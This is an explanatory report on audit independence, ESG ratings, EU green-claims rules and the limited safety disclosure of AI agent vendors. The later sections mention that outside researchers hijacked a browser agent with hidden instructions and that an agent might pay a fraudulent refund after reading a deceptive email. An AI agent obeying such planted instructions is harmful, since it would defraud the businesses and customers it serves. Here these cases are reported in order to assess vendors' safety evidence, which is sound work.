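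More accurate audits reduced pollution almost entirely at the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme violations. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it responded with a closure notice or a disconnection over 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent of the time for readings less than 50 per cent over the limit.

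### What makes an auditor tell the truth

Random assignment of auditors, central payment at a higher fee and back-checks all started together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The bonus started a year later for every auditor in the reformed system, so its effect wasn't tested experimentally. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the trend, when the bonus began. There was no similar jump in the old system, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate.

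Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid a higher fee can go on inventing readings if nobody checks them. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the measurements.

A simple condition shows how the parts fit together. Let *q* be the chance of a back-check, *L* the auditor's loss if caught, and *B* the value of pleasing the client, including future fees. An auditor who cares only about money reports truthfully when

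*q* × *L* > *B*

Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *B* is 10, in thousands of rupees. Then *L* must be above 50. The fee in the reformed system was 45, so withholding the fee for one audit would not be enough, and the auditor would also have to fear losing later work. If *q* were only 0.01, *L* would have to be above 1,000. The severe penalties in the old system may have had so little effect because auditors had almost no chance of being caught.

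Back-checks raise *q*, the chance that a false report is caught. Random assignment and central payment lower *B*, the auditor's gain from lying, because the plant can no longer reward the auditor with more business. The bonus and the higher fee raise *L*, the auditor's loss if caught, because a dishonest auditor has more income to lose.

The condition assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report. But pollution varies from week to week, so two readings may differ even when the auditor's report was true. If back-checks expose only half of false reports, *L* must be above 100. The bonus scheme averaged the gaps between readings across nine pollutants so that one odd reading wouldn't determine an auditor's pay.

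An auditor who files ten false reports gains 100, and the chance that at least one of them gets a back-check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent. If the auditor suffers the loss only once, however many lies are discovered, that loss must be above 112, instead of 50, to deter lying. Penalties should therefore grow with the number of false reports. Gujarat's original rules had such a penalty, since the regulator could void a dishonest auditor's reports for other plants as well.

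### Is independent assignment practical?

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 extra per plant, which covers the back-checks, the auditors' additional work and the equipment that plants installed to cut pollution. They put the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300 per plant, but call these figures "far from definitive" because they rest on strong assumptions. In both years, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed.

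Gujarat's regulator has since adopted such a system outside an experiment, which counters the objection that no authority would. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors at random and have their work double-checked. India followed with national rules in August 2025. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that these rules allow only registered auditors to carry out environmental audits and assign them to plants at random.

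Government adoption doesn't guarantee that the system will keep working. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the national rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

Random assignment also suits some audits better than others. Measuring wastewater takes a day, but an accountant may need months to learn a client's books, and changing accountants every year would waste that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such audits.

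Assigning auditors is harder in a voluntary market. Gujarat's regulator could order plants to accept the auditors they were assigned, but the furniture retailer has no such power over the refund vendor. A large customer can, however, make an audit a condition of buying, and choose and pay the auditor itself.

### Audits of supply-chain factories

Many global brands already use third-party audits to check the factories that make their goods. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, excessive working hours, underpayment and blocked fire exits, and found an average of 6.5 per audit. Sometimes the brand paid for the audit, and sometimes the factory or an intermediary did.

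When the factory or an intermediary paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations, or about 0.6 fewer per audit. They also reported 4 per cent fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may recheck last year's problems and miss new ones, but the data can't show which.

Better-trained audit teams also found more violations. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the auditing company's courses found about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. More experienced teams found more as well, although each extra year added less than the one before. Neither having a graduate degree nor arriving unannounced made a significant difference.

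All-female audit teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more. In interviews, auditors suggested this may be because most of the workers in these factories are women, and they talk more openly to other women.

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories don't explain these results. The company assigned its auditors by language and availability, not at random, but nothing in the interviews suggested that it sent particular kinds of auditors to worse factories. A more serious limitation is that nobody back-checked the audits. A longer list of violations probably means a more thorough audit, but it could also mean a fussier one.

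For the same reason, the 8 per cent effect of payment is hard to compare with the results from Gujarat. The effect may also be small because the brands usually decided which factories needed an audit and who would pay. A factory that pays but can't pick its auditor has less influence over the auditor than a Gujarati plant had under the old system.

Even a respected label can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

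Short and colleagues found that companies choose an auditing firm carefully but then usually let the firm decide which auditors to send. A buyer can easily change this by asking for different auditors each time and for details of their training, even if it can't change who pays.

### Certifying a system and certifying results

Even an honest and skilled auditor checks only what the standard requires. ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, mostly requires procedures. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) lists what a plant must do: define an environmental strategy, plan how to carry it out, carry it out and document the results, audit itself periodically, and correct what went wrong. An outside auditor confirms that the plant has taken these steps, and the certificate is valid for three years.

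The standard generally sets no performance targets. Plants are supposed to comply with local environmental law, but auditors vary in how strictly they enforce this. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, add that a plant can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved.

A certificate of results would instead confirm a measured outcome, such as that pollution in a plant's wastewater stayed below the legal limit on 50 randomly chosen days. A plant could fail that test and still keep its ISO 14001 certificate if it recorded the failures and had a plan to correct them. A clean plant with poor records might pass the test but be refused ISO 14001 certification.

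Potoski and Prakash found some evidence that good procedures can still lead to good results. They studied 3,709 US facilities, of which 151 had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001, and looked at how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of clean-air rules. Since facilities choose whether to seek certification, Potoski and Prakash first modelled that choice, then estimated the effect of the certificate while controlling for each facility's earlier record. They concluded that certification reduced the time in violation by about 25 days a year.

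This estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. Potoski and Prakash report averages that are much closer together. Certified facilities were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and the others 12.5 per cent, a difference of about four days a year.

Blackman found no such benefit in Mexico. He used data on more than 80,000 facilities, 298 of them certified, to match certified plants with similar uncertified ones. Environmental regulators later fined the two groups equally often. Fines are a crude measure because a plant can break the rules without getting caught, but the result suggests that certification had no large and lasting effect on compliance.

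*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 Swedish manufacturers that had an environmental management system with 50 that did not, over 12 years. It found no significant difference in how fast the two groups improved in any of six environmental areas. With so few firms, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The results hinted that firms with a system did better on energy use and waste, and worse on air emissions.

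Studies of ISO 14001 may disagree partly because the standard works in some places and not in others. In *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance*, Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) found that its effect on pollution varies by country and type of environmental impact. They also warn that the usual statistical corrections for self-selection may not be enough, which would weaken both favourable and unfavourable findings.

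Potoski and Prakash suspect that outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better in their study than Responsible Care had done without them. But the Mexican plants had outside audits too. Strong public enforcement may also matter, and Potoski and Prakash don't claim that the standard would work if mandatory rules were weaker.

A certificate also doesn't show that its holder had a good record before certification. In the US data, facilities that had been in violation about half the time were more likely to seek certification than those that were always or never in violation. In Mexico, a recent fine made certification more likely.

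Blackman also describes a 2005 US study by King and colleagues, in which plants that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but having the system certified brought no further reduction. The refund vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also for a management system, so it doesn't show the furniture retailer how often the agent pays a refund it should have refused.

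## Ratings, mandatory reporting and rules on green claims

A certificate like the refund vendor's covers one standard. Investors who want to compare thousands of companies on many subjects use ESG ratings, which combine dozens or hundreds of measurements into a single score. Governments have gone further by requiring companies to report certain figures and restricting the words they may use in advertising, and neither these rules nor the ratings depend on a single auditor's visit.

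### How far ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six prominent agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99. One agency could place a company in the top tenth while another rated it below average.

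Payments from rated companies can't explain why ESG ratings disagree, because investors pay for the ratings instead. To find the causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and energy. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category and estimated how much weight the agency gave that category. The weighted sums closely matched the original ratings, so the researchers could use them to work out where the disagreement came from.

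Differences in scope caused 38 per cent of the disagreement between agencies' ratings. One agency might count a company's lobbying, for example, while another ignores it. Differences in the importance agencies gave each subject caused only 6 per cent. The remaining 56 per cent came from measurement, because agencies judged the same subject by different indicators. One might assess labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases that workers bring.

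Rating agencies disagreed even about facts on the public record. Their scores for whether a company separates the roles of chairperson and chief executive had a correlation of only 0.59. One pair of agencies gave lobbying scores that were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scored well with an agency in one category was more likely to score well with that agency in the others. This could happen if an analyst's general impression of a company influences the individual scores. In that case, 20 good scores from one agency would be weaker evidence than 20 good scores given independently.

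### What a single score hides

If an agency rates AI agents from 0 to 10 on guardrails, human oversight and permissions but publishes only the average, a vendor that scores 9, 9 and 3 gets the same 7 as one that scores 7 on all three. The furniture retailer's agent can pay out money, so weak permissions could cost the retailer a lot, but it couldn't tell from the published score which vendor had them.

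If the agency gave permissions half the weight, the first vendor would drop to 6 and the second would stay at 7. But changing the weights wouldn't correct a bad measurement. The first vendor may have got its 9 for guardrails by having many written policies, while another agency gave it a 4 after testing the agent with attacks. The retailer needs to know what each agency measured before it can use either score.

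Overall scores also look more reliable than the category scores that make them up. The average correlation between agencies was 0.53 for overall environmental performance, but only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. Some of the disagreements cancel out when agencies combine the categories. That helps an investor who wants a rough overall picture, but not someone checking a single claim.

The same problem affects greenwashing research, much of which uses these scores to measure what companies really do. *Greenwashing in Sustainability Reporting* (2025), a review of 88 studies, warns that composite scores obscure which aspect of greenwashing a study has measured.

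Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found some useful information in ESG ratings, especially about the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns. They oppose making all agencies use one method, because that would lock in an imperfect measure, which companies would learn to manipulate.

### When reporting became compulsory

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The law set no limit on emissions, but directors could be fined if they were reckless about complying with the reporting rules.

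*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other EU countries from 2009 to 2018. Its difference-in-differences design compares the change in one group with the change in the other. If UK companies' emissions had fallen from 100 to 85 while the others' fell from 100 to 92, the estimated effect of the law would be only the difference between 92 and 85, or about 8 per cent.

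The study found that the companies' emissions fell by about 8 per cent. Emissions relative to sales fell by about 10 per cent, so the companies weren't simply producing less. Their gross margins didn't change significantly.

The emissions data came from the EU's carbon trading system, which required factories and other large sites to report their emissions and have outside verifiers check them. The figures were therefore comparable before and after the UK law, and didn't depend on what companies chose to disclose in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues left out power stations because the UK introduced an extra carbon charge on electricity producers in the same year.

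Before 2013, anyone could look up each site's emissions, but to get a company's total they had to find out which company owned each site and add up the figures. More than two-thirds of the UK companies also took part in the voluntary Carbon Disclosure Project. The researchers think that a single figure in the annual report made companies easier to compare and to shame. The UK law required a company-wide total, which the original rules of the voluntary US emissions registry did not.

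Other estimates of the law's effect vary. In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) put the reduction at about 16 per cent, but they relied partly on emissions that companies had reported voluntarily. In *Do Climate Disclosure Mandates Help Decarbonise the Economy?*, Witney (2026) describes a study by Tang and Demeritt, who followed 139 firms and found only limited evidence of substantial cuts. Emissions changed by less than 10 per cent between 2014 and 2015 at 72 per cent of the firms, and at about three-quarters they had kept rising or falling steadily since 2012.

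Witney concludes that the UK studies together suggest a real reduction but don't prove that the law caused it. He thinks companies probably made the easiest cuts, which they can't repeat every year. The studies provide no evidence about emissions from suppliers and customers, which are the largest share of most companies' emissions.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, cite the UK result in arguing for standard reports on AI risk. They estimate that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest companies do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. But a reporting rule for agents would be harder to write than one for greenhouse gases, which Downar and colleagues point out are unusual in having an accepted physical measure. Agent vendors have no equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, and two vendors could count "incidents" so differently that their totals could not be compared.

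### Plants that change owners

A company can also improve its figures by selling the operations that worsen them. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) examines 888 sales of polluting US plants between 2000 and 2020. Pollution changed no differently at the plants companies sold than at those they kept.

An environmental incident, such as a fine or public criticism, nearly doubled the likelihood that a company would sell a polluting plant. Buyers were more likely than sellers to be private companies and less likely to have an ESG rating. Many were already the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could keep doing business with the plant.

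After selling a plant, the seller talked more about its environmental policies in calls with investors, and its ESG ratings rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Plants must keep filing the toxic-release reports that King and Lenox used even when their owner changes, so Duchin and colleagues could see that pollution had not changed.

Agent vendors might do something similar if they had to report incidents. A vendor could license the agent with the most incidents to a small reseller and then report fewer itself. To prevent this, records would have to be kept for each agent, regardless of who sells it, as the US pollution data are kept for each plant.

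### Limited and reasonable assurance

Companies often hire an outside firm to give an opinion on their sustainability reports. This is called assurance, and there are two levels.

For limited assurance, the firm mainly questions staff and looks for figures that seem implausible. It then states that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, it also tests records and controls in enough depth to state that the report is materially correct. Reasonable assurance costs more, but it doesn't guarantee that the report is correct.

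Suppose the refund vendor reports that fewer than one in 1,000 of the refunds its agent paid last year were mistakes. A firm giving limited assurance might ask how the vendor counted mistakes and whether any month looked unusual. For reasonable assurance, it would also draw a sample of refunds, compare each with the order and the refund policy, and check that the logs were complete. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, a few questions to the vendor's staff might not reveal it, but a random sample of 300 refunds would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mistake.

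At either level, the opinion covers only what the vendor put in its report. If the vendor leaves out how often its agent reveals customers' addresses, the assurance firm usually won't add that figure. The vendor also normally chooses and pays the firm, the arrangement that produced false audits in Gujarat.

Outside checks can make figures more useful. Downar and colleagues mention a survey in which UK fund managers said the lack of third-party review was an important barrier to relying on voluntary emissions data. Their study doesn't show whether verification reduces emissions, because verifiers checked sites in both groups throughout.

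### Targets that disappeared

Many companies also promise to cut their emissions. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. According to data from the Carbon Disclosure Project, 633 companies met their targets and 88 failed. The other 320 never disclosed the outcome.

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its 2020 climate target when that year arrived. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

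A missing target doesn't always mean the company failed. Some companies replaced theirs with more ambitious ones, and the 320 as a group reduced their emissions by about as much as the companies that met their targets. But where Jiang and colleagues could calculate the result from disclosed emissions, companies would have failed to meet 63 per cent of the missing targets.

Jiang and colleagues found that missing the targets had no significant effect on companies' share prices, media sentiment or shareholder proposals, and generally none on their environmental ratings. Yet companies had gained better media coverage and higher environmental ratings when they announced the targets.

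Few people seem to have noticed the failures. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of these companies admitted the failure. The media covered just three failures, all at companies that had admitted them. At two of the three, the share price fell relative to expectations around the time of the article, by about 6 per cent at Kraft Heinz and 4 per cent at FedEx. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company may lose more by admitting a failure than by hiding it.

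Targets also disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental reporting, possibly because companies under more pressure would rather drop a target than miss it publicly. So if an agent vendor promises an independent security test by next June, the retailer should save a dated copy of the promise or, better, write the deadline into the contract.

### EU rules on green claims

The EU also regulates the claims themselves. Directive 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, has applied since 27 September 2026. It covers claims that businesses make to consumers, so it applies to the furniture retailer's claims about its sofas but not to the refund vendor's claims about its agent.

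Generic claims such as "green" or "eco-friendly" are now illegal unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example by meeting the EU Ecolabel standard. A company can also avoid the ban by giving specifics alongside the claim. A retailer can't just call a sofa "eco-friendly", but it can say that 80 per cent of the fabric is recycled polyester, if that is true.

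The directive also bans sustainability labels that companies invent for themselves, such as a green leaf the retailer designs for its own sofas. A label must come from a public authority or from a certification scheme that is open to all traders and has an independent body to monitor compliance.

A company that makes a claim about future performance, such as "climate neutral by 2035", must publish a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must check progress regularly, and the findings must be available to consumers. If this rule had applied to the 2020 targets, companies would have found it much harder to quietly drop them.

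National authorities and courts enforce the directive, usually after a claim has appeared. For some infringements that affect several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4 per cent of the company's turnover in those countries. It is too early to know whether the rules have made green claims more accurate.

The directive doesn't cover AI agents, but their buyers could ask similar questions. "Trusted" and "responsible" are as generic as "eco-friendly", and a vendor can design its own safety badge as easily as a retailer can design a leaf logo.

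### The dispute over cost

A second law, the Green Claims Directive, would have added checks before publication. INC's *EU* explains that the Commission's 2023 proposal required companies to submit environmental claims and their evidence for assessment and approval. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that without the directive, companies can't make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove true ones.

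The Green Claims proposal came close to becoming law. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, negotiators had met twice when the Commission announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the third meeting was cancelled. It then remained pending for more than a year. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed to withdraw laws that lacked enough support. The Austrian business chamber WKÖ (2026) welcomed the proposal's "definitive" withdrawal under that programme.

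Opponents mainly objected to the cost and complexity. WKÖ's head of retail said that the proposal, together with a separate one on late payments, would have meant an enormous amount of extra work for Austrian retailers. ESG Dive reports that the Commission was also worried about 30 million microenterprises, the EU's smallest businesses. A fixed cost is hardest on them. If checking a claim cost €5,000, a shop with sales of €100,000 would spend 5 per cent of its sales on it, while a chain with sales of €100 million would spend 0.005 per cent.

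Supporters replied that the law could exempt these businesses. Sandro Gozi, one of Parliament's negotiators, said Parliament had already agreed to exempt them. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not withdraw Green Claims Directive if micro-enterprises are excluded* reports that the Commission was willing to keep the proposal if microenterprises were exempt, but the member states' latest position still covered them.

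Weak rules also have drawbacks. Packaging Gateway reports that, according to campaigners, up to 76 per cent of products in the EU carry green claims and more than half of those claims are misleading. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned that withdrawal could embolden less scrupulous traders and erode consumers' trust in environmental claims. If that trust eroded, honest companies would benefit less from making true claims.

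The EU has cut sustainability reporting for similar reasons. The Commission proposed the cuts in February 2025, and Parliament and the member states adopted them in February 2026. The new rules limit the main reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover, and drop a planned move from limited to reasonable assurance.

The Commission estimates that all its simplification measures, including these cuts, could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs. That figure doesn't include what investors and buyers lose when they have less information. With a size threshold, a large company could also sell a polluting plant to one too small to report, in a sale like those Duchin and colleagues studied.

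### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it checks | Who checks | What a breach costs | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESG ratings | A company's overall record, using each agency's own subjects and indicators | Rating agencies, paid by investors | A lower score, perhaps from only one agency | Berg and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.54 between agencies, which measures agreement and not better conduct |
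| UK emissions reporting | Total emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys | The board, the company's auditor and a regulator | Fines for directors who neglect the reporting rules, but none for high emissions | Downar and colleagues found a fall of about 8 per cent relative to European peers |
| Assurance of sustainability reports | Whether a report is materially correct | An outside firm, usually chosen and paid by the company | An unfavourable opinion | The UK study can't isolate one, because both groups had verified emissions |
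| Voluntary emissions targets | Progress towards a target the company set itself | Usually only the company | Generally no significant penalty | Jiang and colleagues found that 61 per cent of companies met their targets, 8 per cent failed and 31 per cent disclosed no outcome |
| EU Directive 2024/825 | Environmental claims and sustainability labels aimed at consumers | National authorities and courts, with independent experts for labels and future claims | Fines under national law | None yet, as the rules have applied only since September 2026 |
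| Proposed Green Claims Directive | The evidence behind an environmental claim | Independent verifiers, before publication | Penalties were still under negotiation | None, because it never became law |

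## What agent vendors publish about safety

Much of the evidence on green claims exists because people could measure pollution without relying on what companies said about it. King and Lenox used toxic-release filings, and engineers in Gujarat took a second reading at the same plant. Agent vendors file no such figures, so most outsiders have to start with what the vendors choose to publish.

### How far the environmental comparison holds

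Agent safety has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, and agreeing on one would solve only part of the problem. A vendor could report wrong payments per 1,000 refunds, but the harm those payments cause depends on how each customer has set up the agent. Suppose a furniture retailer and a watch shop buy the same refund agent, and it wrongly approves 1 per cent of requests at both. The furniture retailer's payment software holds every refund above $200 for an employee to review, so an unreviewed mistake costs at most $200. The watch shop sets no limit, so it could lose $5,000 on a single refund.

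Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on a business platform a "joint product" of the platform and the customer. The vendor can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Both have far less control over the agent's behavior than a factory owner has over the factory's emissions.

Agents also change faster than factories. Factory equipment lasts for years, so last year's emissions are a fair guide to this year's. A vendor can replace the model behind its agent overnight, and some platforms, such as HubSpot's Breeze, select the model automatically. A safety test from March may therefore cover a combination of model and tools that no customer still uses.

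The comparison is even weaker because attackers, unlike pollution, adapt. People who want to defraud a retailer look for whatever its guardrails miss, so a guardrail that blocked every known attack in March could fail in April because somebody had published a new one.

An agent can be cheaper to test than a factory, though, and the test is easier to repeat. A proper audit of a textile plant in Gujarat cost about $800 and required visits in three seasons. The furniture retailer could connect the refund agent to a copy of its order system, fill it with invented customers, send 1,000 scripted requests overnight and compare each decision with its refund policy. At 5 cents a request, the run would cost $50. The retailer could then send the same requests after every update, whereas an inspector can't make a factory repeat its past production to see whether a new filter would have helped.

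Even inexpensive tests require access to the agent and permission to test it. Journalists and buyers who are still choosing between vendors often have neither.

### What the AI Agent Index recorded

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of what vendors publish. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, make changes through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skills, and prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion.

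The 30 agents in the index were 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 agents that operate a web browser and 13 enterprise platforms for automating business tasks. Agents built for a single field didn't qualify, so the refund agent would be excluded, although a platform it was built on might be included.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites, demos and published papers. They opened accounts where they could but didn't test how the agents behaved. A second person reviewed every entry, and the companies then had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23 per cent of the companies replied, and four sent substantive comments.

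Eight of the fields concerned safety: guardrails, isolated environments, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66 per cent) |
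| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60 per cent) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44 per cent) |

Blank entries were much rarer outside the safety category. The whole index had 227, which implies that about 8 per cent of the entries in the other categories were empty.

Test results were especially scarce. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's risks and how it tested them. Many vendors rely on the underlying model's card, but that can't show what happens once the model has tools, memory and permission to act. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud in a conversation might still issue a fraudulent refund after reading a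 deceptive email.

Claude Code was the only agent with published information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

Enterprise vendors mostly wrote about data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for instance, had the security firm PacketLabs try to break into Breeze, but published neither the method nor the results.

The index also casts some doubt on how vendors use the word "guardrail". The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine agents. The vendors of seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no isolated environment or other containment. A product page can truthfully advertise such guardrails even if a customer has never switched them on.

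Twenty agents had documented ways to pause or stop them. Four agents that could act autonomously had none, and some enterprise platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones.

### "A weaker form of safety-washing"

Half of the 30 agents referred to a safety framework, but at most five came with internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues write that this pattern "suggests a weaker form of 'safety-washing'", in which vendors publish high-level safety and ethics frameworks but disclose only some of the evidence needed to assess the risk. It is weaker because vendors don't have to write anything false. The closest parallel in greenwashing is selective disclosure.

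The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* contrasts capability with safety, reporting that vendors disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only 4 of the 13 most autonomous agents. But only 9 of the 30 agents came with capability benchmark scores, so most vendors published few measurements of any kind. The gap in disclosure is clearest between product features, which vendors describe at length, and safety practices.

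The University of Cambridge's announcement of the index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, which the index can't establish. The index uses "None" for a confirmed absence and "None found" where the researchers found no public information. A vendor marked "None found" for third-party testing may have a good report that it shows only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or it may have no report.

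Some blanks are even less informative because one of the eight safety fields records known incidents. The researchers found incidents or reported security concerns for eight agents, so up to 22 of the 135 blanks may exist only because nobody had reported a problem with the other 22 agents. They also searched only in English and Mandarin, and excluded safety work on the underlying model unless it concerned the agent.

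A full set of entries doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. Claude Code had information in every field but was also among the eight agents with known incidents or concerns, though this may partly reflect how many people examine it. Perplexity's browser agent Comet had little safety documentation, and outside researchers found several ways to hijack it with hidden instructions, which suggests that a blank field is a good reason to investigate.

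The AI Agent Index describes the market on 31 December 2025. Its website still showed that edition in June 2026, though vendors can submit corrections at any time. A journalist should check a vendor's current documentation before reporting that the vendor publishes no test results.

### Which AI risks companies acknowledge

Businesses that deploy agents also disclose little about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Of the top 100, 96 used AI in their operations or products. The researchers collected 539 annual reports and other documents, used a language model to mark each passage that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and checked the results by hand. They counted a passage even if the company described no response to the risk.

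Thirty-two of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk at all. The others wrote mostly about familiar problems.

| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 per cent |
| Fraud and scams | 29 per cent |
| Loss of privacy | 26 per cent |
| Security vulnerabilities in AI systems | 15 per cent |
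| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6 per cent |
| AI acting against its designers' or users' goals | 2 per cent |
| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 1 per cent |

The last four rows matter most for agents. Even among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose AI models, only two acknowledged that AI might act against people's goals, while 11 acknowledged discrimination.

The risks that companies acknowledged weren't the ones experts considered most severe. Saeri and colleagues compared their counts with the judgements of 272 AI risk experts and found a correlation of −0.16. Because there were so few risks to compare, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide (−0.54 to 0.28), and a modest relationship in either direction is possible.

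Companies were more willing to describe what they were doing about AI risk. Seventy-one of the top 100 reported a safeguard, but they rarely linked it to a specific risk. For example, if the furniture retailer reported that it had "an AI ethics committee", its customers couldn't tell whether the committee had ever discussed fraudulent refunds.

The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, hasn't fixed this. Reviewers found the 24 reports from its first round high-level and hard to compare or verify. A new version of the scheme, released in May 2026, includes explicit questions about agents, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a company could still describe how it manages AI risk without naming any risk it faces.

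The sample of companies that Saeri and colleagues studied omitted OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it.

### How open model developers are

Both of those laboratories appear in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers developers of the general-purpose models that agents run on. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

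The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline. The researchers rewrote the indicators and scored four companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they also set a higher bar for several indicators. But some companies did become less open. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model and that Google released its documents for Gemini 2.5 late.

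Most of the companies published evaluations of their models' risks, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers can't rule out that a model scored well because it was trained on the questions.

Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on business customers were more open than other companies, whereas Staufer and colleagues found the most missing information among enterprise agents. Both can be true because the two indexes cover different things. The transparency index covers model developers and gives credit for many things besides safety. It also invites companies to submit their own reports, and those that did scored considerably higher. The agent index covers products, many of which run on another company's model. A vendor could therefore advertise that it uses a model from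 a highly rated developer while publishing no tests of its own agent.

A high transparency score doesn't mean a model is safe. A company earns as many points for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing how well its safeguards worked. The furniture retailer should look at the indicators on safeguards and ignore the total.

### How software scores suspect claims

Compiling indexes like these takes months of reading. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to help find company documents, but still reviewed each piece of information by hand. Researchers have also tried to automate the search for misleading claims, at first mostly environmental ones.

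Some detectors look only at wording, which matters because companies seldom falsify their data and more often present themselves in a misleadingly positive light (Calamai, 2025). A simple detector would split a text into sentences, pick out the claims, sort them into vague and specific, and calculate the share that are vague. It would class "Our agent has enterprise-grade guardrails" as vague and "Our agent resisted 940 of 1,000 attacks in May" as specific. If 15 of a vendor's 20 safety claims were vague, the vendor would score 75 per cent.

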